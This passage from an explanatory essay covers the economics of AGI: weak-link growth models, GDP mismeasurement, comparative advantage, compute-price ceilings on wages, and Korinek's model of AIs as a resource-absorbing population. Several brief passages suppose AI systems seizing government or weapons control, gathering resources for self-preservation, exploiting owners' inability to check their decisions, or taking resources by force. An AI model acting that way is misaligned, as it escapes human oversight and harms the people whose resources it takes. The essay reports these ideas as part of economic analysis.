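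Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a long list of such tasks, which they call "weak links". People or machines can do each task, but plenty of one task does not make up for a shortage of another. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. If σ is zero, the scarcest task alone sets output. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited amount of a single task is enough for unlimited output. They set σ to 0.3.

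They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of GDP, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − x)) raised to the power σ / (1 − σ)

| Share of GDP with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly, software) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| 33% (roughly, cognitive work) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
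| 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Infinite software would make the economy only 1 or 2 per cent richer, which suggests that superhuman programming alone would not produce explosive growth. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on σ. Automating 95 per cent of the economy would have the same effect as at least half a century of ordinary growth if σ is 0.3, and an unprecedented effect if σ is 0.75.

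"Nothing else changed" is also a strong assumption, because it leaves the people who used to do the automated tasks with nothing to do. If everyone released from cognitive work were as useful in the remaining tasks as the workers and machines already there, the first figure in the second row would rise from 1.19 to about 1.8. Clancy gives a version of this argument for research. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced researchers all move to the other half, research goes twice as fast. By the same reasoning, automating 90 per cent of the tasks makes it ten times as fast. But each of these gains happens only once. For growth to keep accelerating, machines have to take over the remaining tasks at an increasing pace.

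Long-run growth therefore depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If 5 per cent of tasks always require people, growth in the model eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. If machines can do every task, production no longer needs human labour and the model behaves like the robot economy, except that the robots keep improving. In simulations based on past automation across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, full automation brings the explosion before 2060.

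In the slower simulation, a future with permanent human bottlenecks and one with full automation look the same for about 75 years, so a long record of steady growth is poor evidence about which one is coming.

The historical estimates behind these simulations are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti calculate that, if automation had stopped at the tasks machines did in 1950, American business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points, which greatly weakens the main explanation for past growth.

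Critics have mostly disputed the assumption that human tasks will persist. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by around 2030. Energy or materials might then limit growth, but at a far higher level. Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks are more likely to delay an explosion than prevent one, because scarcity makes the remaining tasks the most profitable ones to automate. Once the last of them is automated, all the capacity that has built up in the meantime comes into use. Clancy replies that firms have always had an incentive to automate bottlenecks, yet growth has stayed at 2 per cent.

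Whether that record will continue depends partly on how automation spreads from one task to the next. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn tasks from data. Data do not wear out, they improve machines at tasks they already do, and they help machines take on new ones. In this model, growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are strong complements. If AI skills do carry over between tasks in this way, past automation is a weak guide, because tractors, for example, did not help anyone automate accounting. By contrast, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI's work will be the last weak link. Machines could do 99 per cent of the work, and it would still have to wait for people to verify it. This seems plausible while people insist on checking, but a company or country could choose to check less.

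AI research has its own bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI researchers cheaper to run, which increases their number, from making them able to do more kinds of task. Human researchers become the limit if AI researchers only get cheaper, and there are too few AI researchers to sustain the acceleration if they only get more capable. A forecast therefore needs to account for both trends.

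Trammell complains that economists bring up bottlenecks even when the question specifies robots that can do everything. Bottlenecks are a reasonable objection to a forecast that AI will soon do most jobs, because the remaining jobs could hold back the whole economy. But the objection doesn't apply to a scenario that already assumes full automation, unless the bottleneck is something other than work. Anyone who raises it should name the task and explain why machines won't be able or allowed to do it.

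### What GDP can miss

All these models concern growth in output, which is usually measured by real GDP. To calculate GDP growth, statisticians weight the growth in each good's quantity by the good's share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 per cent of spending, a 1 per cent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 per cent to GDP. The quantity of a good can therefore multiply many times with little effect on GDP if people spend almost nothing on it, as often happens once it becomes cheap. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

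AI already shows the same pattern. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing rose by a factor of 2.4, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Over a year, the price of AI work of a given quality fell by about 94 per cent, so each dollar bought roughly 16 times as much. Together, these changes mean that AI systems in use did nearly 39 times as much work. Total AI output, which also counts the training of new models, grew less, to about 24 times its 2024 level.

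Very little of the improvement in AI services appears in GDP. Firms buy most of these services as an input, and GDP counts only final products. Statistical agencies are also cautious about adjusting for quality, and treat price falls of 20 or 30 per cent a year as exceptional. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement had passed through to final products, GDP growth would have been 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They regard this as an upper bound because better scores on AI tests do not necessarily mean more useful work. They do not think the missing output changes the headline figures much today. Economists who looked for large errors of this kind in the internet era found only small ones.

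Even accurately measured GDP growth can fall while people become better off. Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and performances grow at 1 per cent a year. People are better off because they have music as well as the same amount of food. But GDP growth falls to 3 per cent when they spend half their money on quartets, and to 1.4 per cent when they spend 90 per cent. AGI could have the same effect on a vast scale if it made every existing product nearly free and people shifted their spending to new products that were still scarce. Trammell thinks GDP growth could then stay modest during what anyone living in that economy would call an explosion.

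The Gulf Times opinion piece *AI will not supercharge GDP growth* takes this argument too far. It imagines a drug, made almost for free in automated factories, that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, and concludes that the drug would count for almost nothing in GDP. The drug's share of spending would end up tiny. But if people spent a lot on it while its price was falling, the increase in quantity during those years would have raised real GDP, and the later fall in its share would not cancel that growth.

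The best defence of GDP is that a change broad enough to transform the economy has to affect the things people spend most of their money on. If goods that make up half of all spending double in quantity within a year, and the rest do not shrink, GDP grows by at least 50 per cent. Korinek and McKelvey expect something similar once AI can replace workers instead of only assisting them. Buyers would then compare AI's price with a human wage rather than with last year's model, so the price might stop falling so quickly and growth in AI output would start to appear in GDP, perhaps abruptly. Even Trammell tentatively grants that GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing.

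This defence works at the height of a transformation but less well at the start. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might take over before GDP accelerates. An AI could gain control of a government or a weapons system without first adding much to economic output, so a policymaker who waits for growth to rise before acting could act too late.

GDP also does not distinguish output people consume from output AIs use for their own ends. A forecast can address both problems by reporting GDP together with the stock of chips and robots (which g = sA − d describes directly), the energy they use, and the amount people consume.

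## Calculating what human work can earn

Most people fund their consumption with wages, so forecasting human consumption requires forecasting wages. Economists who expect people to keep earning well alongside AGI often rely on *comparative advantage*, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than others. A worker can have a comparative advantage even in a job that someone else does better.

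### One person, one AI, two goods

Suppose a person and an AI-run workshop can both make chairs and tables.

| | Chairs in a week | Or tables in a week | Opportunity cost of one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 200 | 50 | 4 chairs |
| Person | 10 | 5 | 2 chairs |

The AI makes chairs 20 times as fast as the person and tables 10 times as fast. But the AI gives up four chairs for each table it makes and the person gives up only two, so the person has a comparative advantage in tables. Both gain if they trade at any price between two and four chairs per table.

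Suppose one table trades for three chairs. Working alone, the person could spend two days of a five-day week on chairs and three on tables, making four chairs and three tables. If the person instead makes five tables and trades two of them for six of the AI's chairs, the person ends up with six chairs and three tables. The AI gives six chairs for two tables that it would have given up eight chairs to make, so each side gains two chairs.

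The theorem guarantees some gain like this whenever opportunity costs differ and trading costs nothing, but it doesn't guarantee an income the person can live on. The person makes five tables a week, and the AI will never pay more than four chairs for one, so the person can't earn more than 20 chairs a week. If food and rent cost 25 chairs a week, that income is too low to live on, even though trading is better than working alone. Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that comparative advantage is consistent with wages too low to buy enough calories.

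The theorem also compares trade with no trade, not with life before the AI arrived. A carpenter who used to earn 40 chairs a week from human customers could lose half of that and still be better off trading with the AI than not trading.

### Smith's argument from scarce compute

The economics writer Noah Smith gives the best-known argument that people could still be well paid, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, first published in 2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. But AI needs compute, which is limited at any moment, and human brains and muscles don't use any.

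In Smith's example, an AI using one gigaflop of computing power can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth only $200. The same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment therefore produces $1,000 less value, so it makes sense to have the human doctor provide the appointment, even though the AI is five times better at it.

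Readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that comparative advantage would still matter however abundant compute became. In Smith's account, more AI makes society richer, and richer people want more from AI, so the opportunity cost of using it on less valuable jobs keeps rising. If income per person reached $10 million, people might readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

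When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that good jobs are possible but not certain, which is a more modest claim than many readers supposed. Smith also stressed that these jobs depend on a constraint that limits AI without limiting people. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too.

### The cost of running another copy

In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute can be used for either medicine or engineering, but not both. If a hospital can rent another gigaflop, though, it can run another copy of the AI as a doctor without taking compute away from an engineering firm.

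Suppose anyone can add a gigaflop for $1. Firms will keep adding them until the next use is worth only $1, and by then AI will be doing both the engineering and the medicine. An AI appointment will then cost $1, so even if five human appointments were as good as one of the AI's, no patient would pay more than 20 cents for each. The human doctor's skill and comparative advantage haven't changed, but the doctor can earn at most 20 cents for work that used to be worth $200.

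Smith's reply about abundance has the same problem. The opportunity cost of a gigaflop is the value of the best use that must go without it, which may be far below the $2,000 that the best use overall is worth. If a firm can rent another gigaflop for $1, using one costs it $1. Rising demand raises that cost only if supply can't keep up.

The blogger Steve Newman raised a similar objection in an email to Smith (*Conversation with Noah Smith*). He asked why anyone interested only in output would spend resources on feeding and housing workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. The opportunity cost of not building the factories would be larger than the opportunity cost that favours hiring people.

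### The ceiling on the wage

The highest wage an employer will pay follows in three steps.

1. A job takes a person one hour, and an AI needs some amount of compute to do the same job equally well.
2. The employer can rent that compute at the market price.
3. The employer will not pay the person more than the AI would cost.

So the ceiling is:

Hourly wage ≤ compute needed to replace an hour of human work × price of compute

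Compute is convenient to measure in hours of AI time, with the price including any electricity and robots the job requires. If an AI needs 0.1 hours for the job and an hour of its time costs $0.10, a person can't earn more than $0.01 for doing it. If an AI hour costs a thousand times as much, or $100, the limit rises to $10. The person may earn less than the limit if the job isn't worth that much to anyone or if too many people are competing for it.

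The ceiling also depends on the job.

| AI time needed to replace an hour of human work | Ceiling at $0.10 per AI hour | Ceiling at $10 | Ceiling at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 hours | $0.0001 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| 0.1 hours | $0.01 | $1 | $10 |
| 2 hours | $0.20 | $20 | $200 |

By comparative advantage, a worker who can do all three jobs should take the one in the last row, where an hour of their time saves the most compute. The price of compute determines whether even that job pays enough to live on.

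Compute already has a market price. In late November, renting one of Nvidia's B200 chips cost $9.52 an hour, up 4.7 per cent in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, human pay is capped at 95 cents for a job that takes a chip six minutes and at $95 for one that takes it ten hours. The older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

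The amount of compute a job needs is harder to find out. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests measuring the two parts of the ceiling together. He takes the longest tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, and divides the cost of running the model on one of them by the hours a person would need. The result is the cost of replacing one hour of human work at the limit of the model's ability.

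METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a related comparison for research work. It estimated that people need about $2,500 worth of time to make an already highly optimised program 1 per cent faster, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to spend on the same task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models' "expenditure horizons", the spending levels beyond which people were cheaper, lay between $0 and $3,300. METR called its $2,500 estimate very uncertain, and newer models have come out since. But for hard research in 2026, the ceiling on human pay was still high enough for a person to be well paid.

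### Which facts decide between a cent and $10

By the end of their emails, Smith and Newman agreed that people should have plenty of work if some limit prevents society from turning ever more resources into AI, because comparative advantage would then apply. The limit could be natural, or it could be a legal one, such as a cap on the energy that data centres may use. Without either, many people could become destitute unless governments shared out the wealth. Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind.

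Smith and Newman disagreed about whether a natural limit on compute is likely. Smith pointed to Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a sign that something besides energy restricts the supply of compute. Newman accepted that each factory costs more but expected the world to keep building them, and Smith conceded that point. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give better evidence for a limit. The annual improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, though the parallel chips that AI uses have kept improving for longer.

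Even a slow increase in compute would eventually lower the ceiling on human wages if AI ran out of valuable work to do. A modeller therefore has to estimate three things that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't provide: how fast the supply of compute can grow, how quickly the value of further AI work falls, and how much compute it takes to replace people in their best remaining jobs.

### What a one-cent wage buys

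A person earning one cent an hour could still buy food, because prices would fall too. Suppose a person can grow a kilo of vegetables in an hour, using only labor. An AI that works ten times as fast and costs $0.10 an hour grows ten kilos in that time, so competition pushes the price down to one cent a kilo. The person's wage for an hour then buys one kilo, the same amount they could have grown in that hour.

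The wage becomes a serious problem when food also needs something that AI cannot make more of. If growing the kilo takes land that a data centre would rent for 50 cents, the vegetables cost 51 cents, and an hour's work, which earns 1 cent, buys about 20 grams. If compute cost $100 an hour and the land still rented for 50 cents, the wage would be $10 and the price $10.50, so an hour's work would buy about 950 grams. Whether people can live on their wages depends on the price of compute relative to the price of land, energy and anything else in fixed supply.

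### Restrepo's model

Restrepo builds the ceiling into a model of a whole economy. People and computers can both do each kind of work:

Work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour, and it varies by type of work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work, including physical and social work, and that compute grows without limit. Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling all the work doubles output. Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute receive what they add to output.

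The assumption about social work is the most surprising. Restrepo grants that patients may value a therapist's human touch, but argues that enough compute could make up for its absence by giving the patient the equivalent of a team of superhuman experts, available at any hour. If that takes an enormous amount of compute, α is very large but still finite.

Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, which are essential for growth, and *supplementary* work. Output can grow without limit while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed, and the price of that work need not soar. Energy production, logistics and science may be bottlenecks, while crafts, hospitality and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics may be supplementary.

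In the long run, computers do some of every kind of bottleneck work, because any bottleneck task left to people alone would hold back growth. This doesn't contradict comparative advantage, although that principle suggests that people and AI should specialise. Restrepo adds that even the classic theory of trade doesn't require both partners to specialise. When one country is much larger, as AGI is in this comparison, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price.

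If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

Output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace all human labour)

Let A be the output gained from one more unit of compute, and α the compute needed to replace a worker at a task. A worker's wage converges to A × α for whichever task within their skills takes the most compute to replace. This is the ceiling described earlier, and here workers earn the full amount. People in supplementary jobs that computers don't do earn less than the ceiling, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable. These jobs can last indefinitely, but their wages don't keep growing.

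As an example, let A be 1, and suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace all human labour.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Labour's share converges to zero because output grows with compute while total wages don't. No one's wage falls in the table. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. On those figures, compute would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match eight billion brains. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years, or less if AI needs less computation than a brain to do the same job.

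Pay has risen before while workers' share of income fell. In the United States, that share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). The paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again while raising average wages, though wages could still fall in some sectors.

### Whether workers gain in total

Restrepo also proves that total wages with AGI are at least as high as before it. Suppose all workers together earned 100 before AGI. If 1 per cent of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods the old way, they would earn 1. If the same group earned only 0.8 in the AGI economy, moving them to the zone would make the economy lose 0.8 and gain 1, because workers are paid what they add. But a competitive economy in this model already produces as much as it can, so the group must be earning at least 1.

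Restrepo states that the proof holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for it, as the vegetable grower did. Restrepo can then show only that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs rises. Restrepo finds this reassuring because "we own these other factors", but tenants who own no land get none of the income from it.

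The result also concerns workers as a whole, so some can lose, and it compares an economy with AGI to one with no computers. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks, and warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to stop paying workers the value they add.

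Wages might reach their final level smoothly or in jumps. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job only when it becomes worthwhile, and total wages rise continuously, though people with a particular skill can see their pay fall for a time. If algorithms are scarce, firms automate each job as soon as somebody works out how. Workers whose tasks remain can earn a large premium for a while, then lose it suddenly when firms automate the last of those tasks. In Restrepo's model, automating the last task always cuts the wage, so a worker's high pay just before AGI is no evidence that it will last.

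### Horses

Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts how people kept using them through centuries of new technology. A horse towing a canal boat could pull 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, but people then sent far more goods. Within about three years of the railway opening between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to 1. But railways relied on horses to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

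Engines then improved over decades until they could do nearly all the work that horses did. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, but by 1960 the number of horses in the United States was 85 per cent below its peak.

In the post's example, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. If freight earns 20 cents per ton-mile, the horse adds $2 a day. But if its upkeep costs $3 a day, the farmer saves $1 a day by getting rid of it.

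Horses lost their jobs even as their food got cheaper, because their upkeep also required things that engines had not made cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors were replacing the animals that ate it. In the discussion beneath the post, the author suggests that other costs, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time, did not fall in the same way. Smith likewise blames the cost of urban land and human care.

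The comparison with horses shows that comparative advantage alone can't keep a worker employed. But people may fare better than horses did, since they can own property, vote and learn new trades.

### Barnett's subsistence argument and Tabarrok's reply

Barnett argues that AGI could push human pay below the *subsistence wage*, which just covers what a person needs to live. The argument uses a production function with labour, capital and land, and counts AGIs as additional labour. As an illustration, suppose that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.5 per cent, while the same increase in capital raises it by 0.3 per cent and in land by 0.2 per cent.

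| What grows a thousandfold | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour only | 3% |
| Labour and capital | 25% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% |
| Labour and capital, while technology improves fourfold | 100% |

The first row describes what could happen if AGIs multiplied much faster than railways and factories. In the second, the economy has built everything it can, and only the limited supply of land lowers the wage. Barnett is fairly optimistic about the early years because AGIs would also do research, and the last row shows that a fourfold improvement in technology would cancel the loss.

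Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because technology has physical limits. Even 1 per cent annual growth in productivity for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AGIs lowers wages. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks until wages recover. An AGI workforce wouldn't shrink until pay fell below what an AGI costs to run, which could be less than a person needs for food.

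Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are guesses informed by the model, not results from it. The argument supports the 100-year figure better than the 20-year one, because Barnett expects technology to be far from its limits for a long time. The argument also covers only wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply as wages collapse, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments.

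The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that Barnett treats people and AI as *perfect substitutes*, so that one AI replaces the same number of workers in every job. Tabarrok argues that engines were about equally superior to horses at everything, whereas an AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists. In that case, more AI makes each person's work more productive, because someone who takes over economics frees an AI for programming. Tabarrok adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors, and that people will own the AIs and spend some of the income on things people make.

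*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Tabarrok notes that economists put the elasticity between more and less skilled workers at just under 2. If the elasticity between labour and AI were similar, more AI would raise wages while reducing labour's share.

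That figure comes from two groups of people, neither of which can be copied. Tabarrok is right that AI's advantage will vary between jobs, but the tractor's advantage also varied in the worked example, where it was five times better at one job and ten times better at the other. In Restrepo's model, α varies between jobs too, and the ceiling still holds. Variation helps workers by letting them move to a job where they replace more compute, but it doesn't help them if AI costs less than their upkeep even in that job. Tabarrok also concedes that wages can fall while people become more productive, if the prices of the goods they make fall faster than their productivity rises.

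Tabarrok expects people to move up to directing AIs, perhaps as heads of companies with AI staff. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects that this assumes most workers have strategic knowledge that complements AI. That assumption may be true of some jobs, but not of enough of them to keep everyone employed.

### When a worker is too expensive at any wage

The ceiling is calculated as if the wage were the only cost of hiring a person. Newman lists several other costs in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. A human surgeon may have a lower success rate than an AI, and a human driver may crash the van more often. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. People may also need years to retrain, and the available jobs could change again by then.

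Suppose an AI can make a cabinet for $10, not counting the wood. A carpenter would waste $6 more wood than the AI and take up $5 worth of a manager's time. The most the workshop would pay the carpenter is $10 − $6 − $5, or −$1, so it wouldn't hire the carpenter even for free. Comparative advantage doesn't help the carpenter, because the theorem assumes that trading and supervision cost nothing.

One reader replied to Newman that AIs would be so busy with valuable research that diverting one to ordinary work would be prohibitively expensive. That answer works if compute is scarce, because a workshop facing a $1,000 charge for the AI's time would accept $11 in waste and supervision to employ the carpenter instead. But if the AI costs a few cents, the same $11 makes the carpenter too expensive to hire, so these frictions do the most harm when wages are already lowest.

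### Work that people want people to do

Buyers may also pay extra because a person did the work, which raises the ceiling:

Hourly wage ≤ cost of the AI + what buyers pay extra for a human − extra costs of employing one

Thompson and colleagues use athletes to challenge Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can replace any work. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a faster machine is no substitute for a runner. They note that such work would not stop the economy from growing, since growth only requires AI to automate enough tasks. But it could change what happens to labour's share of income.

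Suppose output grows from 100 to 10,000, and people always spend 5 per cent of it on human performers, carers and craftspeople. Those workers then earn 500 in total, five times the original economy's output, and labour's share stops falling at 5 per cent. If spending on human services instead stays at 5 while output grows, the share falls to 0.05 per cent. The outcome depends on whether people want to spend more on one another as they get richer. Tabarrok thinks they will, since people now spend the money they save through cheap technology on restaurants and healthcare. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, also suggests that the "relational sector" may stay scarce.

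This kind of demand may not create enough jobs for everyone. Horses still work in racing and pony rides, which require horses, but that work supports far fewer of them than farming and transport did. Similarly, human sport and music can pay a few stars very well while employing few people.

The money also has to belong to someone who wants services from humans, and an AI with its own income and goals might not want haircuts or football. Tabarrok assumes that people own the AIs. Smith assumes this too, but worries that AIs might one day demand to own themselves.

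## Modelling AIs as a population that uses resources and multiplies

An AI that owned itself would have to pay for its own electricity and chips, and it might spend the rest of its income on running more copies. It would compete with people for land and energy, which are needed both to grow food and to power data centres. Most growth models count whatever machines use up as investment that lets people consume more later, so they have no category for this kind of spending. Korinek's 2018 framework treats people and machines as two populations that live off the same resources.

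### Korinek's model

| | People in standard models | Machines in standard models | Both, in Korinek's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they use up | Consumption | Investment | Absorption |
| What they supply | Labour | Capital services | Work of either kind |
| What describes their behaviour | Preferences | Technology | Anything that works like preferences |
| What changes their number | Population growth | Investment and wear | A growth rule for each population |

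*Absorption* is Korinek's term for the resources any entity uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself. People eat food and machines use electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same", Korinek writes in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business).

The third row doesn't require machines to want or feel anything. In an earlier version of the model, in Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), any entity can be described equivalently as behaving as if it were maximising its satisfaction or as if it were maximising the growth of its own kind. A computer virus fits the second description without having a mind. Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (2019) gives a reason to expect advanced AI to fit it too. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that survives, improves itself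 and gathers resources, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would tend to do these things whatever its final goal. The trading agents in *AI Agent Economics* are weak evidence for this, because the researchers built the need for energy into them.

The model has three equations. The first is the growth rule:

Population next period = G × population now

The growth factor G depends on how much each member of the population absorbs. The population shrinks if G is below 1 and holds steady if G is 1. The subsistence level, or upkeep, is the absorption at which G is 1.

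The second equation is the production function:

Y = F(Aₕ × Lₕ, Aₘ × Lₘ, T)

Y is output, Lₕ and Lₘ are human and machine labour, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. T is a fixed factor such as land or energy.

The third is the market-clearing equation, in which the two populations between them absorb everything the economy produces:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y

Textbook models are special cases of this framework. If the growth rule for machines adds what people invest and subtracts what wears out, the machines are ordinary capital. So the framework doesn't itself assume that AIs are agents. The modeller decides that by specifying who chooses how many resources the machines absorb.

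### A worked example of the frontier

Korinek's *absorption frontier* is the set of all combinations of human and machine populations that the economy can sustain. The January 2018 version calls it a Malthusian frontier, after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that populations grow until food runs short.

The numbers that follow are an illustration and not Korinek's own, though the formula has the same form as one in the January version. There are 100 units of land, H humans and M machines. Each human and each machine needs one unit of output as upkeep, and a machine does a times as much work as a person:

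Output = √(100 × (H + aM))

Without machines, 100 people produce √(100 × 100) = 100 units, exactly enough to keep them alive. If there were 144 people, they would produce only 120, and the population would shrink.

If a is 1, a machine does the same work as a person and needs the same upkeep. There can then be at most 100 humans and machines in total, so each machine displaces one person. If a is 4, the frontier has a different shape.

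| Machines | People | Output | What a person can earn | Rent on a unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 67 | 133 | 200 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| 300 | 54 | 354 | 0.14 | 1.77 |
| 400 | 0 | 400 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

The first 67 machines produce more than they absorb, and the surplus feeds 33 more people. Korinek calls machines in this range symbiotic. Beyond 67 machines, each extra machine absorbs more than it adds. At 200 machines the human population falls back to 100, and at 400 machines nothing is left for people.

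Machines become symbiotic when the first one added to a human economy produces more than its upkeep. Here it adds a/2 units and uses 1, so a must exceed 2. Lower upkeep has the same effect as higher productivity, so a machine that worked only as well as a person would also be symbiotic if it needed less than half as much upkeep.

The last two columns show the competition for land. As the machines multiply, they bid up the rent while their work pushes down the human wage. A person's wage rents one unit of land when there are no machines, but only about a ninth of a unit when there are 200.

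The frontier shows how many people could survive, which is a poor measure of how well they would live. At the human maximum of 133, everyone gets just enough to stay alive. As incomes have risen in rich countries, people have not had as many children as they could feed. A population of only 50 people who owned all the land and ran 88 machines would receive about 2.25 units each.

### What decides who gets the resources

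At the human maximum, output is 200. People and machines together earn half of it as workers, and the landowners receive the rest. Each machine earns its upkeep, but each person's wage covers only a quarter of theirs, so people survive on the income from the land, all of which they own.

If the machines own some of the land, they can use the rent to support more machines. If they start with half of it, the economy settles at about 93 people and 218 machines. An initial endowment can therefore determine where the economy settles on the frontier, even if everyone respects property rights from then on.

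Endowments can also change through ordinary saving, because a more productive machine earns more and a more patient one spends less of what it earns. Suppose people and AIs each own half of all wealth and earn the same return on it. People's discount factor is 0.96, meaning that they value a payoff a year from now at 96 per cent of the same payoff today, and the AIs' is 0.99. Under a common assumption about preferences, people spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and the AIs spend 1 per cent. After a century, people own about 4 per cent of the total. Their wealth could still have grown, but the AIs could outbid them for land.

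Korinek also considers how intelligent machines could gain resources outside the market. A machine could collect *agency rents*, which are gains that someone managing another's property can keep because the owner can't check every decision. It could also take resources by force, in which case property rights would no longer determine who controls them.

The January version derives what Korinek calls an "Iron Law of Population". If machines keep getting more productive, the value of an extra human worker and the number of humans both fall towards zero, with three exceptions. Humans survive if they stay at the human maximum and AIs have no property rights. They also survive if AIs have no use for the fixed factors that human goods require, or if AIs need something that only human labour can provide. The second exception seems unlikely to hold for energy, and the third no longer applies once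 machines can do every job.

The first exception is stricter than the illustration requires. People who kept half the land for ever could farm it alone and feed 50, however good the machines became. Trading would let them support more people, 93 if machines were four times as productive as people and about 315 if they were 16 times as productive. Wages would fall almost to nothing, as the law predicts, but people would die out only if they lost their land.

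### An economy without people

According to Korinek, an economy does not need human customers, and the common objection that nobody else would buy what the machines make is a fallacy. In the last row of the table, 400 machines produce 400 units and use all of them. Every seller would have a buyer if, for example, a mine sold ore to a steelworks, the steelworks sold steel to a robot factory, and the factory sold robots to the mine.

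This shows that such an economy is possible, but not that the present economy is becoming one. Korinek lists developments consistent with the rise of AI agents, such as higher pay for programmers, higher land prices in Silicon Valley and a falling labour share, but high demand for tool AI would have the same effects. Korinek also suggests that large technology companies already resemble artificial agents, because they absorb growing resources while their shareholders have limited control. The comparison is useful, but people still own the shares and can sell them to pay for their consumption.

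### Whether an AI's spending counts as consumption

Korinek notes that at the human maximum, people may own the machines, or the machines may be free but own nothing. The allocation of goods is the same either way, but the national accounts would differ, as in Byrnes's example of slavery. If a farm grows food worth 100 and its workers eat 40 of it, final output is 60 when the workers are enslaved and 100 when they are free and buy the same food with their wages.

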